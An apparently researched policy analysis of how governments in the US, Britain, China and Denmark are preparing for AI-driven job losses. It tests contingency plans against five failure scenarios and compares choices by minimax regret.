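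Economists and policy researchers who want governments to prepare now make similar arguments. They say that severe disruption is plausible, even if nobody can say how likely it is, that institutions take years to build, and that existing policy assumes displaced workers will find jobs. If all of this is true, a government that waits for proof will act too late. The claim about existing policy is the easiest to check, because laws and budgets are public.

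### Who is calling for preparation

On 13 July 2026 more than 200 economists and AI researchers, 16 of them Nobel laureates, released a joint statement on AI and the economy. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026) lists its organisers as Ajay Agrawal, Tom Cunningham, Anton Korinek and Erik Brynjolfsson, who led the payroll study of young workers. The signatories think AI may become radically more powerful within ten years. They warn that it could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, and far faster. They see large-scale job displacement among the risks and much higher living standards among the possible gains. They want economists, policymakers and technology leaders to start building institutions that steer AI towards helping people.

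The statement proposes no policies. *We are driving in the fog* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes it as a demand for better evidence from people who admit that they lack it. Sceptics such as Acemoglu signed it, as did the chief economists of OpenAI and Anthropic. It is short and avoids the questions that would divide them, such as who should pay for support and whether to slow automation. Their agreement is good evidence that informed people take severe disruption seriously, but it does not support any particular measure.

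Korinek, an economist on leave at Anthropic, argued that societies had decades to adapt to steam, electricity and computers but may have only a few years to adapt to AI, so "waiting for certainty means arriving too late".

Governments have reason to plan for mass unemployment even if it is unlikely. In *AI is coming. Prepare for the worst*, written for the Grattan Institute, an Australian think tank, Wiltshire and Chang call mass unemployment unlikely and expect AI to assist workers more often than it replaces them, at least in the near term. They still want the Australian government to prepare, because long-term unemployment does lasting damage and a government with options ready can act quickly. They consider JobSeeker, Australia's main payment to people out of work, far too low for a time of mass unemployment. They suggest considering unemployment insurance, which many other rich countries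 already have. A government setting up such a scheme during a crisis would first have to decide who pays in, who qualifies and how to check past earnings.

*Preparing for AI labour shocks should be a resilience priority for Europe*, from the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, urges the EU to test its policies against a scenario in which half of all knowledge work becomes automatable within three to five years, instead of the 20 to 25 years that planners commonly assume. The test would examine whether benefits and retraining could cope if finance, administration and professional services all shed staff at once, and whether tax revenue would hold up if company profits rose while employment fell. The think tank does not predict this scenario. It compares the exercise to planning for pandemics or interrupted energy supplies, which governments do without knowing whether either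 will happen. The 50 per cent figure describes how much knowledge work is exposed to automation and is not a forecast of lost jobs.

In *The Consequences Of Inaction On AI-Driven Job Loss Are Coming Into View* (2026), Roa Powell of the Institute for Public Policy Research (IPPR), a British think tank, describes a political "timing trap" in which governments cannot realistically make large changes to spending before the harm is visible, and by then it is too late. Britain's largest tax revenues come from sectors such as finance and professional services, where AI could displace many workers, while most of the companies likely to profit from AI sit outside its tax base. Displacement could therefore raise the need for support and shrink the revenue that pays for it. IPPR's scenarios range from no British jobs lost to 8 million.

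Powell also points out that ministers had promised an "industrial revolution in a decade" and suggested that AI could automate 62 per cent of the work of the most junior civil servants, yet had said little about job losses. Two events later in the year fit this description. In *Prepare or decline* (Kendall, 2026), a post published on 30 November 2026, the former technology secretary Liz Kendall argued that AI had not so far been a top priority for the government, and that its effect on jobs was arguably more pressing than the existential risks. On the same day the prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a parliamentary committee that he had needed persuading to appoint an AI minister to the cabinet.

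The best example of policy that assumes jobs will be available also comes from Britain. *What's Plan B?* (Freedman, 2026) discusses a recent report on youth unemployment by the former minister Alan Milburn. Milburn acknowledges that AI could have a large impact, but he assumes a labour market with plenty of jobs and offers no alternative if they fail to appear. One report cannot show what every government assumes, so the claim needs testing country by country.

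### What the United States has prepared

A contingency plan needs an assumption about what could go wrong, a trigger, money, and a person or agency responsible for carrying it out. Most American proposals include one or two of these.

Between 15 March 2025 and 15 March 2026, members of Congress introduced six bills explicitly about AI's effects on work, according to *How Congress Is Approaching AI’s Labor Market Impacts*, a review by the AI governance research institute GovAI. The bills would mainly improve data and support training, through pilots, grants and tax credits for employers. Both aims make sense in almost any scenario. GovAI questions whether anyone can reliably attribute layoffs to AI, which some of the bills would require, and whether the training schemes could grow fast enough if displacement came quickly. It says a fuller response would need stronger unemployment insurance,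 policies that governments can scale up as the effects grow, and planning for drastic change in the labour market. These missing measures are roughly what a contingency plan would contain.

The sums are also small. A December 2025 bill would give the National Science Foundation $6 million over five years, or $1.2 million a year, to run a competition for forecasts of AI's effects on work, according to Nextgov's *AI’s impact on US workforce receives renewed legislative scrutiny* (2025). In July 2026 a bipartisan pair of senators was still pressing for better data, according to Roll Call's *Lawmakers want better data on AI’s workforce impacts* (2026). The experts in that report expected AI to change people's tasks more than to cause mass unemployment.

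Later bills address the bad case more directly. In August 2026 three House Democrats introduced a bill whose stated purpose is to protect workers from mass unemployment caused by AI, according to Office of Representative Greg Casar's *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026). Senator Mark Kelly's September bill would tax the AI industry to pay for an AI Horizon Fund, which would support training, paid work that leads to a credential, and a stronger safety net, according to supporters quoted in Office of Senator Mark Kelly's *Make AI Work for Americans Act* (2026).

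The nearest thing to a contingency plan is the bill that Senator Ron Wyden introduced in October with three other Democrats. It would allow unemployment benefits to last 52 weeks once the unemployment rate reaches 8.5 per cent, compared with the present standard of up to 26 weeks (Blake, 2026, *Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears*). The bill also provides for full federal funding of extended benefits (US Senate, 2026, *Stability and Opportunity for Workers Act*). The plan therefore has a trigger, funding and an existing system of state offices to make the payments. It does not require anyone to prove that AI caused a job loss.

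The bill has two weaknesses as a plan for AI. First, the unemployment rate would have to more than double from November's 4.0 per cent before the 52 weeks applied, and the rate can stay low if displaced people leave the labour force. Second, the bill would require every state to offer at least 26 weeks of ordinary benefits, but states would have until January 2028 to comply. If changing the rules of an existing programme can take more than a year, building a new one would probably take longer, which supports the claim that institutions are slow. The bill will also lapse if it has not passed when the present Congress ends in early January 2027.

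American law already extends unemployment benefits when unemployment is high, and a section of Wyden's bill would improve the triggers for doing so. "No plan" is an exaggeration if it means that nothing would happen in a severe downturn. But the existing plan is for recessions, which are temporary, and the United States has not adapted it to a shock in which jobs may take many years to return.

Brookings' *Getting to all-of-the-above* (2026) offers the best-known verdict on the American debate, that the flurry of proposals has produced "a soup, not a plan". The ideas address different problems over different periods, and nobody has fitted them together. To sort them, Brookings divides the measures into four groups:

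| Group | Purpose | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Brakes | Buy time by slowing the replacement of workers, without discouraging AI use in general | Laws reserving some work for people; required assessments before automating |
| Steers | Influence the choices of employers and workers | Public purchasing that favours tools which assist workers; recruitment into nursing and skilled trades |
| Buffers | Reduce the harm from lost work | Unemployment insurance; wage insurance; a right to retraining |
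| Shifts | Change the role of paid work or the ownership of wealth | A shorter working week; public wealth funds |

Some of these groups are easier for a government to hold in reserve than others. It can keep buffers ready until a trigger is met, because it can extend or raise a benefit within weeks if the law and the payment system are ready. Some brakes could work the same way. Steers take years to have an effect, since a student who chooses nursing today will not qualify for some time, so a government has to begin them before it knows whether it will need them. Shifts involve a political choice about who should own wealth and how much people should work, and no measured condition can settle that choice.

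The states have acted more than Congress, mostly by restricting how AI is used. In 2025 Illinois barred the use of AI in place of community college teachers and mental health professionals. California and several other states require human judgement where algorithms influence sensitive decisions, such as whether a health insurer pays for treatment. Lawmakers in New York have proposed taxing companies that replace workers or denying them subsidies, and New Jersey has several bills on a right to retraining. Brookings notes that the main goals of these laws were often safety and openness towards the public. The laws cover a few occupations, and their protections would not increase if displacement accelerated.

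Some planning has begun at state and city level. New York's governor has created a FutureWorks Commission of business leaders, labour leaders and policy experts to recommend ways to protect workers' economic security. New York City's comptroller has published scenarios for AI's effect on the city's finances. Neither is a plan until a legislature funds measures and someone has the duty to start them. Brookings also doubts that governments could deliver much more through their present systems. The United States spends a smaller share of its economy on training than other advanced countries and gets poor results. Reforms can lag years behind the evidence on what works.

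### Britain, China and Denmark

Britain has done more to study the problem than to prepare a response. Kendall, as technology secretary, promised in *Liz Kendall’s speech at Bloomberg* (2026) to help people through the changes AI brings. Around the same time, the government announced a Future of Work Unit to track AI's effects on employment, and it has also created an AI Economics Institute. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announces an October 2026 package that includes £10 million a year to work out how AI will reshape jobs and how the country should prepare. The package also gives an extra £120 million to the AI Security Institute, which tests models for dangerous abilities, and £165 million to a programme on biological threats.

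In November, Andrew Western, a minister at the Department for Work and Pensions, set out the government's position on jobs in a written answer, published as UK Parliament's *Employment* (2026). The Economics Institute, which has £23 million of funding, will do research to let the government respond to shocks in the labour market. An AI taskforce has worked on strategy and growth since July. Every adult can take free AI training, with a target of 10 million workers trained by 2030. The government sees "little evidence that employers are replacing workers with AI today" but is monitoring future trends, including the number of entry-level jobs. Western did not say what level would prompt action. The training helps people who keep their jobs or find new ones, so it rests on the same assumption as the Milburn report.

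The ten-year plan that Burnham promised in July could have filled the gap, but it was still unpublished on 12 November (Gopal, 2026, *Andy Burnham’s 10-year plan*). Freedman cites a press report of a "last minute scramble" to put AI policies into it. Britain's Government Office for Science published scenarios in the summer that include a collapse in entry-level recruitment, but officials have not attached funded measures to that scenario. Responsibility is also unclear. Kendall notes that Britain no longer has a dedicated technology department, and wants a named minister in every department to set out what AI means for its work.

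In July 2026 China chose not to set a numerical target for urban jobs over the next five years, the first such omission since the 1990s, according to a newsletter reposted in beSpacific's *We Must Act Now* (2026). It did not announce a replacement. A target commits officials to producing a certain number of jobs whatever happens, so its absence may mean that the government no longer trusts its own forecasts. It could equally reflect a shrinking working-age population or slower growth. Either way, omitting the target does not create a plan with a trigger, a budget and someone responsible for it, and it removes a measure by which people could have judged whether the government was failing.

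Denmark has a more developed system, which it built long before generative AI. Firms can dismiss staff fairly easily, unemployment insurance is generous, and the state runs active programmes of retraining and job search. Brookings presents this system, known as flexicurity, as a possible inspiration for American reform, while Wiltshire and Chang list it among the more radical options for Australia. Support starts when someone loses a job, so nobody has to decide whether AI was the cause, and spending rises with the number of claimants. But easy dismissal can speed up displacement, and retraining helps only if other employers are hiring. AI has not yet tested the system, since chatbots have had almost no measurable effect on Danish earnings or hours.

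| | Bad case assumed | Trigger | Money | Owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six US bills, 2025–26 | No | No | Pilots, grants and tax credits | Federal agencies |
| Wyden's bill | High unemployment from any cause | Unemployment rate of 8.5% | Federal funding of extended benefits | Federal government and states |
| US state laws on AI at work | No | No, the rules always apply | Little needed | State regulators |
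| Britain | Yes, in official scenarios | No | Research and training | AI minister for strategy; no clear owner for mass job loss |
| Denmark | Individual job losses, with other jobs available | Each lost job | Standing benefits and training | Existing employment and benefit services |

None of these covers a severe, lasting loss of jobs and also has a trigger and committed money. So the claim about existing policy holds, at least for the countries here, but in a narrower form than "governments have no plan". These governments have ordinary safety nets of very different quality, some research and a growing number of proposals.

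### The case against planning for AI job losses

Employment has held up well. American unemployment is still low, and the Centre for Future Generations concedes that European unemployment had fallen to 5.8 per cent by 2025. The most direct case against special measures for AI is *Don't get fancy with your labor market fixes for AI*, an economist's article in the online magazine The Argument. It cites several studies that found no mass disruption. The economist also doubts that AI caused the early fall in young people's employment in exposed occupations, because the fall began as soon as ChatGPT appeared, before firms knew how to use it. Later payroll data weaken this point, since the employment gap was still widening in mid-2026.

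Stable employment figures cannot disprove a forecast that employment will stay stable until a rapid change. But supporters of preparation could make this argument every year that nothing happens, and a government could use it to justify preparing for almost anything. The figures should therefore affect how much a government spends. Strong employment is a good reason to hold back large permanent programmes, but not to put off drafting a law, testing a payment system or choosing a trigger, which all cost little.

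Past automation also supports the sceptics' case. Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate that industrial robots lowered American employment between 1990 and 2007, but no mass unemployment followed. When telephone companies automated the work of operators, later generations of young people found other occupations. Forecasters at the consultancy McKinsey expect something similar from AI, and say the American economy could create more jobs over the next decade than automation replaces (Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues, 2026, *Workforce in motion*).

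That history would defeat the argument at its first step if new work always absorbed displaced workers as fast as old jobs disappeared, but the same evidence gives reasons to doubt that it does. Telephone operators whose jobs were automated suffered, although the workers who came after them did not. In the McKinsey forecast, about 11 million workers may need to change occupation, and only about one in seven of them could do so with little or no retraining. Even in this optimistic forecast, more than 9 million people would need substantial help. In *The AI-Jobs Paradox*, the economist Harry Holzer similarly expects AI to create jobs as well as destroy them, and calls for policies that help workers adjust. History is a reason to concentrate on temporary support and movement between jobs, and to keep permanent income schemes for the scenario in which new work does not come.

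AI-specific programmes could waste a lot of money. The Argument gives the example of Hinton's warning about radiologists. If Congress had created wage or training subsidies for them in 2016, it would have spent public money on one of the best-paid medical specialties. Targeting has not become much easier since. Lichtenberg reports that Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, compared five measures of exposure to AI and found that they disagree most about the jobs people worry about most, such as telemarketers, tax preparers and writers. It would also be hard to prove what caused each job loss. Officials running an AI version of Trade Adjustment Assistance, the former US scheme for workers who lost jobs to imports, would have to decide whether a dismissed accountant lost out to software, high interest rates or a badly run firm.

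GovAI describes a two-sided risk, in which overreaction wastes resources and underpreparation leaves workers without support. The danger of waste is a strong argument against schemes for named occupations and tests of whether AI caused a job loss, but not against a benefit that anyone can claim after losing work. Brookings' *Workforce policy for the age of AI* (2026) takes a middle position, arguing that uneven effects call for targeted and adaptive policy instead of sweeping intervention. Targeting help by observed harm, such as a rise in a region's long-term unemployment, would avoid most of the waste.

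Critics of special schemes therefore propose repairing unemployment insurance, which already operates in all 50 states, covers every industry and expands when more people claim it. The economist in The Argument wants a safety net that could handle an industrial revolution, a stock market bust or a financial crisis without anyone having to predict which is coming. The Economic Policy Institute's *A pro-worker AI policy playbook* likewise recommends reducing the harm of losing a job for any reason, and Equitable Growth's *Five policy planks to prepare U.S. workers for dislocation* (2026) rejects uncertainty as an excuse for inaction.

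This is the best of the objections, but a government that accepts it would still have to do much of what supporters of preparation want. The Argument's economist admits that people waited months for payments during the Covid-19 pandemic and that many workers still do not qualify, so the government would have to start repairing the system before the shock. Even after repairs, unemployment insurance would do little for a graduate whom nobody hired or for a worker who moves straight into a job at half the pay, and the payroll data and economists' forecasts point to these harms more than to mass unemployment. A general safety net is the right foundation for a moderate, temporary shock but is incomplete for a long one.

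Governments might also improvise better than supporters of preparation assume. In March 2020 Britain announced a scheme to pay the wages of workers whose firms had closed in the pandemic, and employers could claim from it a month later. For income support, then, waiting for a crisis may not mean acting too late. But Britain was fast because it could pay through tax records that employers already kept, and American states with old computer systems were much slower. Job losses from AI would also lack the sudden, obvious start of a lockdown, so a government might argue about their cause for years before using its emergency powers. The pandemic suggests that governments can leave some details, such as the size of payments, until a crisis if they already have working records and payment systems.

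Gene Sperling, an economic adviser to Presidents Clinton and Obama, argues in *On AI* (Sperling 2026) that proposals for a universal basic income or an "AI dividend" accept higher joblessness when policy should aim at full employment. His objection affects what a plan should contain, but not the case for preparing one. A government that had prepared only payments would have no way to create jobs when they were needed, and job schemes alone would offer little if AI outperformed people at nearly every task.

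AI companies have their own reasons to call for preparation. Warnings of mass displacement also advertise how capable their products are, and Brookings reported in June that OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing what could be among the largest share offerings in history. OpenAI's published economic proposals include taxes on robots, a national wealth fund and a four-day week, while Anthropic's include wage insurance and capital accounts for every American. The chipmaker Nvidia took part in the task force behind *Realizing AI's Promise for All Americans*, a December 2026 report by the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), an American think tank. The report recommends support for workers through potential disruption. Powell fears that if governments stay silent, the debate will be left to companies whose rhetoric suits their public image.

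The warnings may still be true despite these interests. Companies that sell AI also have reasons to play down job losses, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has told workers that they will lose their jobs to people who use AI rather than to AI itself. Think tanks such as Grattan and IPPR, which have no AI products to sell, have also called for planning. The conflict of interest matters more when choosing remedies, because each proposal determines who pays. A wealth fund that owns shares in AI companies gives voters a stake in those companies' profits, and perhaps a reason to oppose rules that would reduce them. A tax on the industry, as in Kelly's bill, puts the cost on the companies directly. Officials who rely on company proposals for their contingency plans could also adopt the companies' view of who should bear the cost.

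## How the transition could fail, and how to test a plan against each failure

A contingency plan needs an account of what might go wrong. The British Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) describes five versions of 2030, and AI causes mass unemployment in two of them. Other governments can use these scenarios too, since much of the detail is not specific to Britain.

### Five versions of 2030

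The Government Office for Science, which advises ministers on scientific evidence, built its first set of scenarios in 2023 with more than 70 experts. They chose five factors that matter greatly for the future of AI and that nobody can predict, and defined two extreme outcomes for each, which gave 32 combinations. The team discarded those that made no sense, and the experts voted for the five they found most varied and informative among the remaining 13.

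The June 2026 edition keeps this framework but rewrites every scenario. It also treats labour displacement as a separate, sixth uncertainty, because firms can use AI widely without replacing many people. The other five are capability, adoption, security, global cooperation and distribution (who controls the best models and who can use them). Each scenario has a score from 1 to 5 on each uncertainty. The ends of the scale are the extremes the office finds plausible for 2030, so a capability score of 1 still means AI much stronger than in 2026.

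The office gives no probabilities. It deliberately leaves out any response by the British government, because a scenario that already includes a policy cannot be used to test whether that policy works. The job losses are therefore what might happen if ministers did nothing.

| Scenario | Capability | Adoption | Displacement | Jobs by 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 1 | 1 | Layoffs or less hiring, mainly in junior and routine roles |
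| Open Frontier | 1 | 3 | 3 | Large layoffs in technology, finance and professional services; most people find work, often for much less pay |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 4 | 2 | Many new roles, stable unemployment and rising real wages |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 5 | 4 | Recession-level unemployment and weak growth; only half of those replaced find new work |
| Take-Off | 5 | 4 | 5 | Unemployment above recession levels despite fast growth; only half of those replaced find new work |

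Stronger AI does not always displace more workers. The Open Frontier scenario has weaker AI than Augmented Growth but loses more jobs. AI is equally capable in Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy, but workers fare very differently. In Augmented Growth, laws, customs and a shortage of computing power keep people involved in most tasks, and most firms use AI to produce more. In Transformation Economy, an AI replacement costs far less than an employee, and most firms automate many of the jobs that people can do remotely. A government that followed only the test scores of new models could not tell which of these two scenarios it was heading for.

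The estimate that only half of those replaced find new work is a judgement made within a scenario, and it covers a short period. In both scenarios AI becomes able to do most remote work only in 2029, so displaced workers have had at most a year or two to find other work. For Transformation Economy, the office expects more of them to find jobs in care, hospitality and construction during the 2030s, at much lower pay.

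None of the five stories follows an employer that cuts its staff for AI and then finds that the AI cannot do the work. The scenarios also treat a fall in AI investment as background, although it could eliminate jobs by itself. A government that wants to test a plan thoroughly should therefore consider five kinds of failure: workers losing jobs faster than they can find new ones, new jobs that pay less or are in other places, AI that underperforms after staff have gone, a collapse in AI investment, and growth whose income does not reach workers or the state.

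### Displacement faster than absorption

Transformation Economy describes how workers could lose jobs to AI faster than they find new ones. Once AI can do a whole remote job cheaply, the firms that automate first can undercut their rivals, who then follow even if they would rather wait. Firms cut staff and stop hiring at the same time, so displaced workers compete with new graduates for few openings. In this scenario, workers who lose jobs or pay spend less, which cancels almost all the growth AI would have brought.

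The recession of 2007–09 is a useful precedent, although its cause was financial. *On the Persistence of the China Shock* (Autor, Dorn and Hanson, 2021) compared American commuting zones, areas where people both live and work. By 2009, the recession had lowered the share of working-age people with jobs by about 3.5 percentage points in a zone with average exposure, compared with a zone that escaped it. In 2019, ten years after the recession ended, the gap was still about 1.7 points, though part of it may have had other causes. Other research found that local unemployment rates recovered while employment rates did not.

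Planners can test for a shortage of retraining places by comparing the number of places with the number of people who would need them. If AI displaces 1 million people in a year and the retraining system has 200,000 places, the last people in the queue wait about five years, even if nobody else joins it. A plan passes only if it includes enough income support to cover that wait or a way to add places quickly.

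### New jobs that pay less or are somewhere else

An economy can add as many jobs as it lost without helping the people who lost them. The best-studied example is the China trade shock, the surge of Chinese imports that followed China's opening to foreign trade. China's share of the world's manufacturing exports rose from 3.1 per cent in 1991 to 17.6 per cent in 2015. American makers of textiles, furniture and home electronics could not match the prices. The United States lost 1.5 to 2 million manufacturing jobs to this competition between 2000 and 2007, according to *How the China trade shock impacted U.S. manufacturing workers and labor markets* (Autor, Dorn and Hanson, 2025).

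That loss stayed where the factories had been. It was modest for an economy as large as the American one, and economists had expected it to spread thinly as workers moved to other industries and regions. The 2021 study compared commuting zones at the 75th and 25th percentiles of exposure to Chinese imports. Between 2001 and 2019, manufacturing employment as a share of the working-age population fell by 1.18 percentage points more in the more exposed zone. In a zone with 100,000 people of working age, that is 1,180 extra factory jobs lost.

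Other industries did little to replace the lost jobs. For every 100 factory jobs lost to trade, total employment fell by between 74 and 97, depending on the data source, after adjusting for population changes. Trade competition stopped intensifying around 2010, but the employment rate in exposed zones had not recovered by 2019. The worst-affected places relied heavily on manufacturing and had few graduates. Of the 38 hardest-hit zones, 33 had more than a quarter of their jobs in manufacturing, and in 33 fewer than a fifth of working-age people had degrees.

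Records that follow individual workers show that manufacturing workers in exposed zones became less likely to move away than similar workers elsewhere. Autor and colleagues suggest that money, family ties and attachment to a place may have kept them there. Most stayed in manufacturing until they retired, but their pay grew more slowly. The highest earners had nearly caught up with similar workers elsewhere by 2019, while many of the lowest earners lost their jobs.

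The places recovered better than these workers did. By 2013, new jobs in shops, clinics, schools and restaurants had fully replaced the factory jobs lost to trade, so a government that counted only jobs could have concluded that the problem was over. But the new jobs went mainly to people who had been children in 2000 and to immigrants taking their first American job, and about two-thirds of the overall job growth was in the lowest-paid third of jobs. The employment rate also stayed low because the population grew faster than employment.

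Young people who never entered manufacturing account for 56 per cent of the long-run fall in its employment. Similarly, AI has so far affected employment mainly by reducing the hiring of young people. The young people who stayed out of manufacturing often found other jobs, so this pattern is less alarming for them than for older workers, as long as other industries are hiring.

The damage from the trade shock varied by country. *Places versus people* (Autor, Dorn and colleagues, 2025) reviews research showing that job losses were especially large in the United States and Britain, whose exports to China grew little. Germany and Switzerland lost fewer jobs because they sold much more to China. Japanese areas exposed to Chinese imports gained jobs because their firms bought cheap Chinese components and exported more. This suggests that countries will adjust to AI more easily if they supply something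 the AI industry needs, or if their firms use AI to win new customers.

Many graduates work in the office jobs most exposed to AI, which should make recovery easier than it was after the trade shock. American areas with many graduates eventually recovered more jobs than they had lost to Chinese imports. However, unlike the trade shock, AI can reach the same occupation in every city at once, so an accountant who loses a job in Manchester may find no more openings in London. A town that depends on a few call centres has more in common with the factory towns. American coal-mining areas are a further warning about relying on people to move. Coal employment fell from 263,600 in 1979 to 80,400 in 2000, but the population of the mining areas fell significantly only about 25 years after the decline began.

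### AI that underperforms after the staff have gone

Suppose an insurer buys a system that settles nine in ten claims as well as its staff did. It dismisses the claims team and cancels its trainee scheme. The rest of the claims are difficult, with missing documents or signs of fraud, and nobody left at the firm knows how to handle them. Managers spend a year treating the errors as temporary. By then the best of the old team have retired or found other jobs.

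Stopping training can cause a shortage of experienced staff that lasts for years after training resumes. If a senior claims handler needs five years of experience and an insurer stops taking trainees from 2026 until 2029, the trainees it hires in 2029 will not be senior until 2034. One insurer could fill the gap in months by hiring from competitors, but if they bought the same AI system, they will be looking for the same people, and the whole industry will be short of them.

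Early signs of this failure include the fall in entry-level hiring, but there is no well-measured case of a whole industry regretting its cuts, whereas the effects of the trade shock have been measured well. A shortage of experts could also follow when AI works well. In Transformation Economy, entry-level recruitment collapses in many sectors while demand for experts holds up, and firms run short of them as the older generation leaves.

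Public services face the same risk. A government might automate benefit claims to save money, then find during a wave of job losses that the system rejects many people with unusual work histories. Claims would rise when the office no longer had the staff who could settle them. A plan that covers only mass unemployment would miss this risk, and could pay people to leave occupations that employers will soon need again.

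### An investment bust

The AI boom supports many jobs that do not depend on AI working well, such as those of the builders, electricians and makers of electrical equipment who supply data centres. If investors stop believing that AI companies will earn enough to repay them, the companies cut their spending and those jobs are lost first. Share prices also fall, which makes households poorer, and lenders become cautious, so other firms that depend on credit stop hiring.

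The fall in technology shares in the autumn of 2026 was a warning. On 5 November the Nasdaq Composite, an American share index dominated by technology companies, fell 5.5 per cent to 24,315, about 12 per cent below its October record (The Next Web, *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months*, 2026). The PHLX index of chip companies lost a quarter of its value over October and November (24/7 Wall St., *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month*, 2026). Reuters linked the November fall to worries about financing, returns on AI spending and possible limits on building data centres (*Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year*, 2026). After another drop on 4 December, the Nasdaq stood at 24,187 (Xinhua, *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens*, 2026).

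These falls are not yet a bust, since builders and manufacturers were still hiring in November. They are also weak evidence about whether AI will displace workers, because AI shares can fall for different reasons. In Slow Burn, the market falls in 2028, AI progress slows after that year, and few workers lose their jobs to AI. In Open Frontier, the market also falls in 2028, but because freely available models have become good enough that most customers stop paying for the best ones. AI keeps spreading and firms keep cutting staff, so a government that took the fall in shares as proof that the danger had passed would be wrong.

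The Government Office for Science expects any downturn to be milder than the 2008 crash, because AI companies have often funded investment from past profits. In Slow Burn, start-ups collapse and British business investment shrinks, but there is no recession. The argument about past profits relies on a 2024 Goldman Sachs analysis and may now be weaker, because investors were worried about financing two years later.

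A bust could also stop AI from doing the work it took over. If a supplier goes bankrupt, its customers lose the system that replaced their staff, even if it worked perfectly. Before cutting jobs, an employer can check whether another supplier or its own former staff could take over the work if the supplier failed.

### Growth that goes to capital or abroad

An economy can grow while its government gets poorer, because governments tax wages more heavily than many other kinds of income. In an invented example, a British firm pays an employee 100, and the state collects 30 of that in tax. The firm replaces the employee with an American AI service that costs 40, keeps the other 60 as profit, and pays 15 of that in tax. The firm gains, but the state's revenue from the job halves. If the employee stays out of work and receives 20 in benefits, the state loses 5 where it used to gain 30.

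The price of the AI service matters too. If the supplier has few rivals and can charge 80, the firm's extra profit is only 20, the tax on it is 5, and the state ends up 15 behind. But if the service costs 40 and the employee finds a new job that pays 60 and yields 15 in tax, total revenue is back at 30. Helping people find new work therefore protects public finances as well as workers, even when the new job pays less. The example ignores price cuts, which would leave customers with more to spend and return some of the money to the state through sales taxes.

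In the Transformation Economy scenario, two American companies serve most users of the leading AI systems, profits from British finance and professional services go abroad, and tax revenue falls while welfare spending rises. In the Take-Off scenario, the British economy grows as fast as it did in the post-war boom, and wealthy households and investors keep demand high. The income goes mainly to people who own assets, while millions have no work.

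Local governments in the United States have already experienced a version of this. Research reviewed in Autor and colleagues found that Chinese import competition reduced local tax revenues and public services, which may have made the affected places less attractive to new employers. For AI, the national evidence still consists of warnings. In September 2026, Darren Jones, a former British Cabinet minister, raised the same concern about tax revenue and welfare costs as IPPR's Roa Powell, according to International Business Times UK's *Darren Jones Warns AI Job Shock Could 'Crack' UK Economy* (2026).

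The problem would be different in the United States, where most of the leading AI companies are based. More of the profits would stay in the country, so the government could tax them if Congress agreed. A country that buys its AI from abroad has fewer ways to tax those profits, and new taxes would have to reach companies that do little of their business there.

### Running a real plan through the failures

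The Government Office for Science recommends testing a policy against all five scenarios to find where it stops working. The Department of Health and Social Care has tried this with the three scenarios that have the most capable AI, because it saw the question for the health service as how to use advanced AI, not whether it would exist. It then checked the scenarios in interviews with clinicians, regulators and people in the AI industry. It wanted to find actions that would make sense in all three.

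The same method can test the measures the British government has announced for workers. A written answer that UK Parliament published in September 2026 lists AI training for more than 400,000 young people, and new apprenticeships and job placements, in addition to the AI Economics Institute and the free AI courses for adults.

In Augmented Growth these measures would work well, because employers are hiring people who can use AI. They would help much less if workers lost jobs faster than they could find new ones, because training does not create jobs. A displaced accountant who moves into care work would gain little from AI skills and would still face a large pay cut. Courses in using AI also do not preserve people's ability to work without it, which employers would need if AI systems failed. In a bust, placements with AI companies could disappear. If the tax base shrank, the training budget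 would come under pressure just as demand for training rose. The research institute could help in every case, but only if someone has the money and authority to act on its findings.

The obvious repair is to add a remedy for each failure, but some remedies make another failure worse.

| Remedy | Failure it eases | Failure it can worsen |
|---|---|---|
| Slowing automation by law | Displacement faster than absorption | Income going abroad, if foreign rivals automate first |
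| Encouraging firms to adopt AI quickly | Income going abroad, if local firms keep the gains | Displacement, and staff cuts for AI that underperforms |
| Retraining people to build data centres | Displacement faster than absorption | An investment bust, which would put them out of work again |
| Subsidies for keeping existing staff | AI that underperforms | Slow absorption, if the jobs never become viable |
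| A public fund that owns AI shares | Income going to capital | An investment bust, which would shrink the fund |

The last row is mostly a problem of timing. A public fund invested in AI companies would have gained during the boom and lost heavily in the autumn of 2026. If a bust also raised unemployment, the fund would shrink just when the government needed it to pay for support. Holding a wide range of stocks would reduce the risk, but also the fund's share of AI profits.

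The trade shock shows a similar conflict between helping places and helping people. Money for struggling areas suits older workers who will not move, but it also helps newcomers, who took most of the new jobs in the American zones. Moving grants help the few who leave but shrink the tax base of the towns they left. A government must decide whom it most wants to help before it can tell whether either policy has worked.

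### Choosing without knowing which failure will come

Planners can compare plans by their regret, without estimating how likely each future is. A plan's regret in a given future is its loss there minus the loss from the best plan for that future. A cautious government picks the plan whose largest regret across futures is smallest, a rule statisticians call minimax regret.

A simple version has three futures. In the mild one, AI spreads slowly and workers find new jobs. In the severe one, workers lose jobs far faster than they find new ones. In the disappointing one, AI underperforms after firms have cut staff. The government can wait, or it can prepare by drafting laws, testing payment systems and setting triggers. It can also commit now to a large permanent programme, such as an income for every adult. The figures below are in invented units and combine all losses to the public, including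 the cost of the policy.

| Choice | Mild AI: loss (regret) | Severe AI: loss (regret) | Disappointing AI: loss (regret) | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 (0) | 100 (70) | 10 (2) | 70 |
| Prepare | 5 (5) | 40 (10) | 8 (0) | 10 |
| Commit now | 40 (40) | 30 (0) | 45 (37) | 40 |

In the severe future, the permanent programme has the smallest loss, 30, and waiting loses 70 more. In the mild future, waiting loses nothing and the programme wastes 40. Preparing is the best choice only in the disappointing future, but it loses at most 10 more than the best choice in any future. This gap, called regret, reaches 40 for the programme and 70 for waiting, so preparing has the smallest maximum regret.

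That result depends on the plan working. If claims systems crash or the trigger does not respond, preparing might lose 95 in the severe future instead of 40. Its largest regret would then rise to 65, and committing to the permanent programme, with a largest regret of 40, would be the better choice. Preparing remains the best choice only if it loses no more than 70 in the severe future. Waiting loses 100 there, so preparation has to prevent at least 30 per cent of that loss.

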